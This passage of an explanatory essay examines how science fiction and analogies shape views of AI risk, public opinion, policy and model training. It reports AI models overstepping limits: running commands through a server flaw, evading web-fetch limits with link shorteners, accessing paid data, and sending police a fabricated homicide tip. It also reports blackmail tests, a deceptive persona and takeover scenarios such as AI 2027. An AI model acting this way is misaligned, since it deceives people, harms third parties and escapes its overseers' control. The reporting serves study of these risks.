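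The psychology in the essay has aged less well than the logic. Yudkowsky writes that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the more striking experiments of this kind. How far a film shifts people's estimates therefore has to be measured. Whatever the size of that effect, films about murderous computers are not evidence of how real computers behave.

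### The cost of detail

Adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down.

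The same thing can happen with a story about AI. If it has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12.

The story has about a 12% chance of happening, but a reader who finds every step quite likely may well think the whole story is quite likely too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave six steps leading to catastrophe by 2070 probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

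Multiplying probabilities can also make a real danger look negligible, since anyone can divide an event into more steps. People easily forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. For instance, if AI has taken over AI research and acquired aims nobody chose, its developers have probably missed some warnings, so they are more likely to miss the next one. If the six probabilities should have been 90% instead of 70%, the result rises from about 12% to 53%.

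The more important reply is that many routes can lead to the same outcome. Suppose there are five routes to a permanent loss of control, each with six steps that are each 70% likely. Each route then has about a 12% chance of happening. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. But routes to the same outcome usually share some steps, such as the existence of a very capable system, and the more steps they share, the less each extra route adds to the total chance.

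| Steps that all five routes share | Chance that at least one route happens |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| The first | 42% |
| The first three | 30% |
| The first five | 17% |

People rarely give several independent arguments for a conclusion, at least aloud. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The arguments had a median of five premises, and only 6.1% of the conclusions rested on more than one line of reasoning. In one of their examples, the optimist, Yann LeCun, has the stronger structure, with three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion through a single nested argument. That does not settle who is right, because some of Yampolskiy's premises, such as the impossibility of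 a perpetual motion machine, are practically certain, so they barely lower the probability of his conclusion.

### *AI 2027* as a scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its research. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. By autumn 2027 the company has a system that outperforms the best human researchers, and its safety staff find signs that the system is misaligned. A small committee then has to decide whether to continue.

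The story has two endings. In one, the committee continues, later systems gain control of industry and weapons, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological agents. In the other, the company returns to a model that its staff can monitor more easily and builds a safer superintelligence, which gives a few people enormous power.

The authors were trying to forecast. They extrapolated trends, ran war games and asked experts for criticism, and they dated their predictions so that readers could check them. Still, the whole sequence is extremely unlikely to happen in that order and in that year, as is true of any forecast this detailed, including an optimistic one. People who remember only the year in the title may think the authors were sure of it, but three of them have since given later dates.

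Many of the details are not needed for AI to escape human control. It could happen without a Chinese theft or biological weapons, and in 2035 instead of 2027. It needs only four steps: AI takes over AI research, the resulting system has aims nobody chose, its developers fail to notice or go ahead anyway, and the system gains enough power that nobody can stop it. At 70% each, the four steps together have a 24% chance, twice the chance of six such steps. The 70% is invented, and a sceptic might put any of the steps at 20%. But people can investigate these four claims, and a mistake about China or the date would not settle the argument.

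Yudkowsky's point about drama still applies a little, because both endings are dramatic. A story in which a shortage of electrical transformers stalled progress for ten years would have been much duller, and fewer people would have read it.

### When a risk resembles a film

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film. The cryptographer Matthew Green once divided people who worry about AI safety into those with possibly addressable concerns about biased content and those "who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner replies in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people turn to fiction because history offers so few examples of new technologies threatening everyone, and he is surprised they don't do it more. This explains why people draw on fiction, but it doesn't show that they are right.

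An idea is no less plausible for having appeared in fiction. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, airmen drop them by hand and they keep exploding for weeks. A physicist who dismissed such weapons in 1933 as something out of Wells would have been right that nearly all the details were unrealistic, but wrong to conclude that nobody could build an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard had read the novel the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

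A writer who posts as skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the comparison with *The Terminator* is largely fair. Skynet fits both parts of the worry about AI, that people may create something more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet doesn't hate anyone, although critics of the comparison often object that real AI would not come to hate humanity. In the first film it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Its self-defence is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources, because these help with almost any goal.

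skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the war is far too even, since a superintelligence would hardly need decades of gun battles. But in that case the real danger would be worse than the film. skluug also thinks it is dishonest to deny a true resemblance just to avoid sounding foolish, and that it confuses listeners who then hear about machines killing everyone.

Trying to avoid comparisons with *The Terminator* has led to at least one error. In Vox, Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the film, and summarised a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took this to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator".

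skluug is right about the plot and about the two claims. But both claims say only what *may* happen, and the film does nothing to make them more probable. skluug suggests that people write such stories because AI might really turn on humanity. People also write a great many stories about vampires.

Another way to dismiss the fear is to trace it to culture. In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018), Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, contrasted a Western tradition that separates humans from everything else with Japanese Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. Japan's most famous fictional robot, Astro Boy, is a hero. But when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries for a 2007 paper, they found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and Americans were the most positive. About half of the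 participants came from online communities for owners of a robot dog, so the survey is weak evidence about whole populations.

Culture probably influences which dangers people imagine, and it may explain why Americans picture a metal soldier rather than a failing electricity grid. But a fear that comes from culture can still be justified, and a lack of fear can also come from culture. To find out whether an AI system will work around its restrictions, people have to observe what such systems do.

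### The machines of 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published examples of unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites and servers. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

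In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing on 18 July. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form for information about the killing. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

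This looks most like the apprentice's broom. Somebody gave a broad order with an incomplete list of exceptions, and the machine carried it out in a way that any sensible person would have avoided. Wiener's point about time also applies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Their spam filter had been an effective safeguard, keeping the tip from reaching investigators. Unlike the broom, which only did as it was told, Claude invented a witness without being asked.

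Most of the other cases are less like the broom, because Goethe's broom never meets a restriction. Anthropic calls them "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI reported a similar tendency in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it held back. Claude acted as though its task mattered more than the restriction, which is closer to HAL's problem of conflicting orders.

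HAL goes on to kill to avoid being disconnected, whereas nothing in the October cases suggests that Claude was protecting itself. Anthropic had already examined more serious incidents during hacking exercises, in which the models behaved unlike Skynet on almost every point. Anthropic found that they never stopped working on the exercise they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide the evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

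One finding is harder to fit into any of these plots. Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that the systems it was attacking were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but kept attacking, whereas the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" doesn't know that it is flooding the house. Wiener's advice to specify the purpose more carefully is not enough for a system that can describe the harm and still continue, so developers also have to train it to stop.

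Behaviour closer to the rebel plot has appeared in staged tests. Anthropic says that leading models took harmful actions in earlier experiments involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and that in newer ones a model acts against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. It also reports substantial progress in reducing the misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. These experiments are partly fiction, since researchers made up the companies and emails, but the models' responses were real. They show that such behaviour is possible under those conditions, but not how often it would occur in ordinary work.

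The October report doesn't give a rate either. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which Claude misbehaved. Ten cases would be alarming in a thousand runs, but much less so in a hundred million. Without the total number of runs, people can easily pick the case that best matches a film they like.

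### What fiction can contribute

Good thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. It has contributed to thinking about AI partly by showing that a failure is conceivable before anyone has built the machine. In Isaac Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The robot must obey orders and, as a lower priority, protect itself. But the men gave the order casually, this robot's self-protection is unusually strong, and there is danger near the pool. At a certain distance the two rules balance, so the robot circles the pool while the men run out of time. Few readers in 1942 would have guessed that a machine with sensible rules in a sensible order could fail like this. An engineer can look for the same fault in any system that weighs one instruction against another.

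Fiction also supplies words for discussing machines. "Robot" has been useful for a century, although Čapek's robots were made of something like flesh and the word now suggests metal. "Rogue AI" is less helpful, because it covers both a model that tries to escape and a model that goes too far in carrying out its assigned task.

Thought experiments are probably fiction's most valuable contribution, because some of their conclusions hold whether or not the events could happen. Williamson's *With Folded Hands* shows that an unlimited rule to "guard people from harm" conflicts with letting people run their own lives, since almost everything people enjoy carries some risk. The story doesn't show how likely a real system is to follow such a rule to the end.

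A developer can get more from these stories by keeping only the mechanism. In Goethe's poem, that is an incomplete order and the lack of a way to stop, and a developer can test for both. For instance, before sending Claude to random web pages, a tester could have listed the actions its instructions did not forbid, which might have included using a form for reporting murders to the police.

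## What the comparisons do to public opinion and policy

A comparison can influence people whether or not it is sound. Researchers use the term "framing" for presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out and suggest a judgement or a remedy. Much of the evidence on how metaphors frame a subject comes from topics other than AI, and the best-known experiments are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

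Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast emphasised policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly wanted to look for causes and improve schools or the economy.

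In a second experiment, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" had nearly the same effect. The word mattered only when it described crime. Participants who just thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor gave similar answers whichever word they were given. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to find out more about police or prisons, but it made no difference when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the facts that follow it. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the crime figures.

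These experiments had no neutral version, so they could not show how much either metaphor changed people's opinions. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that said "Crime is a problem". They also tested versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced either metaphor later in the report. In four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, they found no effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after the report, people favoured enforcement more after reading it, however it described crime.

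Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one of the five possible answers had changed its meaning. People saw neighbourhood watch programmes as a form of enforcement in 2011, but as closer to social reform by 2014. With that answer reclassified, readers of the beast version were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the data from Steen's largest experiment and in a new one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky justified the change with a separate survey, but the result is fragile because it depends on how one answer is classified. They then ran a simpler test with only two answers, more street patrols or better education, and found a difference of about eight points.

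| Experiment | Beast | Virus | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% | not tested |
| 2011, one word | 71% | 54% | not tested |
| 2014, Steen's largest, original classification | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 2015, two possible answers | 61% | 53% | not tested |

The percentages are the shares of people whose answer, or first choice, favoured enforcement. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the two-answer test of 2015, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as that between the metaphors. The metaphor's effect is probably real, but much smaller than it first appeared.

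### The average effect of a political metaphor

A larger body of evidence supports that judgement. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical message, with 34,783 participants in total. It reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

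The average effect size (d) was 0.11. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read the metaphor would lean further in its direction than a randomly chosen person who had not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. Metaphorical words alone had a d of only 0.04. Messages built around a metaphorical idea, such as an election report focused on who is ahead, had a d of 0.22 even without racing vocabulary. The d for such messages was lower, at 0.11, on topics in science and education. Metaphors changed beliefs more than attitudes and had no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

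Even these figures may be too high. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles but 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and books, which suggests that experiments with larger effects were more likely to be published in journals. The studies are also hard to compare because researchers in different fields mean different things by a "frame", as Stone (2026) points out in *Narrative Frames*.

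On this evidence, a journalist who calls an AI system "Skynet" once will change few readers' minds. A public debate that treats AI as an arms race throughout might have more effect, because the metaphor then determines which facts people discuss. But experiments in which people read one short text cannot measure the effect of years of repetition.

### The "Pandora's box" experiment

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested messages about AI on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults, surveyed in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and one group read nothing more. A second group also read that some people say AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" (the "social progress" message). A third instead read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and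 could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). The fourth group read both messages.

The researchers combined each of these four texts with four image conditions, which made 16 groups. People saw either no image, an Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI of an *Avengers* film. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support for AI.

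| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both texts | 2.55 |
| No added text | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only clear difference was between the social progress text and the Pandora's box text (d = 0.17). A randomly chosen reader of the social progress text would be more favourable to AI than a randomly chosen reader of the Pandora's box text about 55% of the time. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no text, so the experiment does not show that the Pandora's box text lowered support.

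The images had no clear effect on their own, but they mattered in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about social progress and saw Siri and the Echo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the Pandora's box text and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from a picture until they read a matching text. That is plausible, but this difference exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With roughly 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest.

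The experiment also reveals less about the myth than its name suggests. "Pandora's box" is the researchers' label for a type of news story. The text warned of danger without mentioning Pandora or a box, so the experiment compared a warning with a promise. To measure what the comparison adds, researchers would have to give two groups the same warning and mention Pandora to only one. The pictures of Skynet come closer to testing a comparison, and they had no effect by themselves.

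The result is also old. People answered in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and few of them had ever talked with a capable AI system. People who now use AI every day may have firmer opinions that one sentence would hardly change. But a warning may be more convincing now that AI models have broken into real computers.

### The metaphors people choose themselves

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, rather than giving them one. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They used a language model to group nearly 12,000 usable answers, then refined the groups by hand until they had 20.

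The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8%, genies and other mysterious beings 4%, gods 1%, and thieves 0.5%. Nuclear weapons and Pandora's box do not appear among the 20 groups. People may still know those comparisons and accept them, because the question was about how AI works, while the comparison with the bomb is about what AI might do.

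Ordinary Americans' metaphors for AI changed quickly over the period. They compared it less often to computers and search engines and more often to friends, teachers, assistants and robots. By the researchers' automated measures, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. This happened during months when prominent people were warning of extinction.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. This does not show that the metaphors caused the difference. Someone whose drawings a company has used without permission may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

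### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics worry more that frightening comparisons will distract people than that they will persuade them. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities says that the vivid scenarios in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

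In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

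Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, as they should have if the distraction claim were right. In the first experiment, they slightly increased it. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, but they also tended to rate those harms as more likely. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the headlines had no reliable effect on views of present harms after the same correction. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

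*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as evidence for a general rule that concern about one danger of AI rarely reduces concern about another. The experiments support the rule for members of the public who have just read some headlines. They are a weaker reply to critics who are thinking of institutions, because someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers highly, while a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has time for only a few bills. To test the critics' claim about institutions, researchers would need to check whether coverage, funding or legislation on present harms fell when attention to extinction rose. These might even have risen, because a government that sets up an office to examine AI for one danger can use its staff to look for others.

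### Concrete harms and the will to act

Talk of extinction may fail to make people act, even if it does not distract them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, on the grounds that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Nobody has personal experience of a superintelligence, so it is harder to relate to than a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, which any parent can imagine.

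An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth.

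The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them leads to action. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and did not see the problem as political. The test also used only three messages per theme, which is a small sample. The mental health theme had a low average because of a single unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

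Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. That could make them careful, since they would waste money on messages that failed, but it could also make them too quick to conclude that one message works best. The test took place before the incidents of 2026, so a message about losing control of AI could not mention the break-in at Hugging Face.

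Their explanation does not easily fit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which they count among the films that mobilised the public, because nuclear war is as deadly a subject as extinction by AI. They reply that the danger did not seem abstract in 1983, when millions of viewers could still remember bombed cities from the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If so, comparing AI with the bomb might make AI seem less abstract by evoking those memories, and the better score for weapons of mass destruction than for existential risk is consistent with that. But it is not clear that the film changed opinions. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy.

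### Five points at which an analogy can affect policy

A comparison can have greater consequences if it persuades the right official or judge than if it persuades members of the public. In the Institute for Law & AI review, Matthijs Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can shape how a society responds to a technology.

Metaphors can affect a technology at the first stage, when it is being invented. Engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept working on it after General Motors cancelled its early electric model, the EV1. The second stage is research into the technology's effects, where the way people describe it influences which experts take an interest. For instance, the comparison between software code and legal texts drew in lawyers. At the third stage, a metaphor can help put a problem on the political agenda. Campaigners against landmines and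 blinding lasers succeeded partly by describing the injuries vividly, although the phrase "killer robots" has so far helped the campaign against autonomous weapons less.

At the fourth stage, a metaphor makes some remedies look more natural than others. Lawmakers who think of an AI system as a product will tend to apply product safety law, which deals poorly with dangers that arise during development. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face's servers was not yet a product. The fifth stage takes place in legislatures and courts, where analogy is part of the normal method, since judges decide new cases by asking which old ones they resemble.

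Search engines are a clear example of the fifth stage. Maas notes that in the mid-2000s American courts tended to compare them with newspapers. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy activists in New York sued the Chinese search company Baidu for leaving their writings out of its results. The judge compared Baidu to a newspaper editor who decides what to print. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1974 that a state could not force a newspaper to publish a politician's reply, so the judge concluded that the Constitution also protected Baidu's choices and dismissed the case. The activists would have had a much better argument if he had compared Baidu to a telephone company, which must carry everyone's calls.

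This is better evidence of influence than most, because the judge had to publish his reasons and the analogy was one of them. But a judge may reach a conclusion first and look for an analogy afterwards. A similar choice of comparisons now affects AI companies. US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its developer may get some of that protection, but if they treat it as an author, the developer may be liable for its false statements.

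A metaphor's influence on government departments is harder to trace. Maas argues that the US military's description of the internet for years as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea or air, helped to expand the military's role in computer security and bring about US Cyber Command. The word probably did help, but malicious software had also infected the Pentagon's networks in 2008, which was a strong reason to reorganise anyway. The same doubt applies to the 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AI, because the commissioners might have wanted the programme regardless and chosen the name to sell it.

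### Presidents at the cinema

*WarGames* (1983) is the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous machine influencing a government. In the film, a teenager uses his home computer to dial into a military computer that controls nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later he described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

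The evidence of influence is fairly good here. Reagan asked a specific question because of the film, Vessey checked the facts, and a policy on the same subject followed. But the film only prompted the question, since specialists had been describing the weakness since at least 1967, when Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote a paper on it. Ware also told the film's writers that their plot was realistic. The film influenced policy through its story of an intruder with a telephone line, rather than the computer that could not tell a game from a war.

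In its report on the computer crime law of 1984, a House committee also described the film as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. But in the summer of 1983 the FBI had caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at Los Alamos. Congress would probably have acted on that alone, and no one can say how much the film added.

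The evidence that a film shaped President Biden's AI policy is much weaker. When Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, said that if Biden had not been worried already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The White House had announced on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in the United States, that it was already working on an executive order, though people often retell the story as the reason for the order. Reed also said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned how software can copy a person's voice. Reed's remark about the film shows that it made an impression, but not that the order would have been different without it.

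In the Pentagon, *The Terminator* has mainly supplied vocabulary. General Selva spoke of the "Terminator conundrum" in 2016, but the phrase cannot have caused the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which was adopted in 2012 and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 1984 film could have influenced the people who wrote the directive, but showing this would require evidence from their drafts or recollections.

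These cases are also a biased sample, because journalists report it when a president watches a film and then acts, but have no reason to report the many films presidents watch without doing anything afterwards.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics also accuse AI companies of using frightening comparisons for their own benefit. Hoes and Gilardi connect this charge with a 2023 article in *Scientific American* by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender. Investors may conclude that a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. If fear leads to licences and compulsory tests, these cost a small rival more, relative to its income, than they cost a market leader. Talk of extinction could also draw attention away from the books a company has copied.

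There is some evidence that AI companies seek weaker regulation in private than they call for in public. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that AI could cause significant harm to the world and proposed a licensing agency for the most powerful models. The next month, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law that would have applied to its own systems.

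The most obvious reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The industry as a whole also does not act as if fear were good for business. Trippenbach and colleagues point to several new political funds in the United States that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. One company could still gain from a reputation for caution while its competitors lose, so this evidence is stronger against a claim about the whole industry than a claim about one firm.

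Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that talk of extinction does not make the public forget present harms, even if companies hope it will. But the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues found existential risk to be the theme least likely to mobilise people. If that is right, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have little to fear from raising it. Neither result shows what any company intends, or how investors respond.

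A company's motive also does not determine whether its warning is true, so people have to judge the danger by test results, incidents and the arguments of those with nothing to gain. A warning is more credible when the company accepts a loss it could have avoided. The pauses of 2026 are therefore better evidence of sincerity than any comparison with the bomb. Lobbying records are another test of sincerity, because they show whether a company that asks for strict rules in a speech still supports them once they are in a bill.

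## How stories about dangerous AI affect AI models

Stories about dangerous AI may influence AI models as well as people, because developers train the models on huge collections of text that include these stories.

### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's weights to make the right tokens a little more likely. Eventually the model can continue different kinds of text, such as recipes and ghost stories, in the appropriate style. It can also continue a character's lines, because predicting what Sherlock Holmes will say next requires some grasp of how Holmes talks.

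If someone types a question into a pretrained model, it may continue with more questions instead of answering. To turn the model into an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. This later training teaches the model which character to play and how that character behaves.

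No company can train a model for every situation. In an unfamiliar one, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Its instructions usually tell it that it is an AI, and the pretraining text is full of AIs, including HAL, Skynet and the hypothetical scheming AIs in safety researchers' papers. A model with no grudge or plan might therefore act like a hostile AI because that is a likely way for the text to continue.

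Models can pick up a behaviour from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspects that something similar is happening by accident. In his 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, he argues that training a model to predict text about powerful AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", but he has noticed that the misbehaviour of real models matches earlier predictions suspiciously well. The people who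 made the predictions may have understood AI, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

One fairly clear case involves a leading model, Claude 4. During training, Anthropic found that it sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts of those experiments had got into the training text. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. But the transcripts were research data about a Claude model, so they may have influenced Claude 4 more than a novel about a machine with another name would.

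### Training models with and without text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of the hypothesis. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text without documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human minds such as HAL as evil, which made up about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction, so the study tests the effect of text about AI in general, not just fiction.

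The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to its own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, writing no documents for them, to see whether any effect carried over.

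| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had the largest effect. It carried over to the held-out questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers, although the same AI model wrote all the questions in the same format. Filtering also helped, which supports the hypothesis because it suggests that the text about AI already on the web leads models to make worse choices. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the hostile stories, so it is unclear which kind of text was responsible.

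The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and did not raise it on the held-out ones. Random guessing on questions with two answers would give a rate of 50%, so both models were, on average, close to guessing. None of the four models was trained on a similar quantity of invented documents about something harmless, which would have shown how much of the change came from the subject matter.

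Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training. Afterwards, the model that had learned from documents about misaligned AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. The benefit of good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

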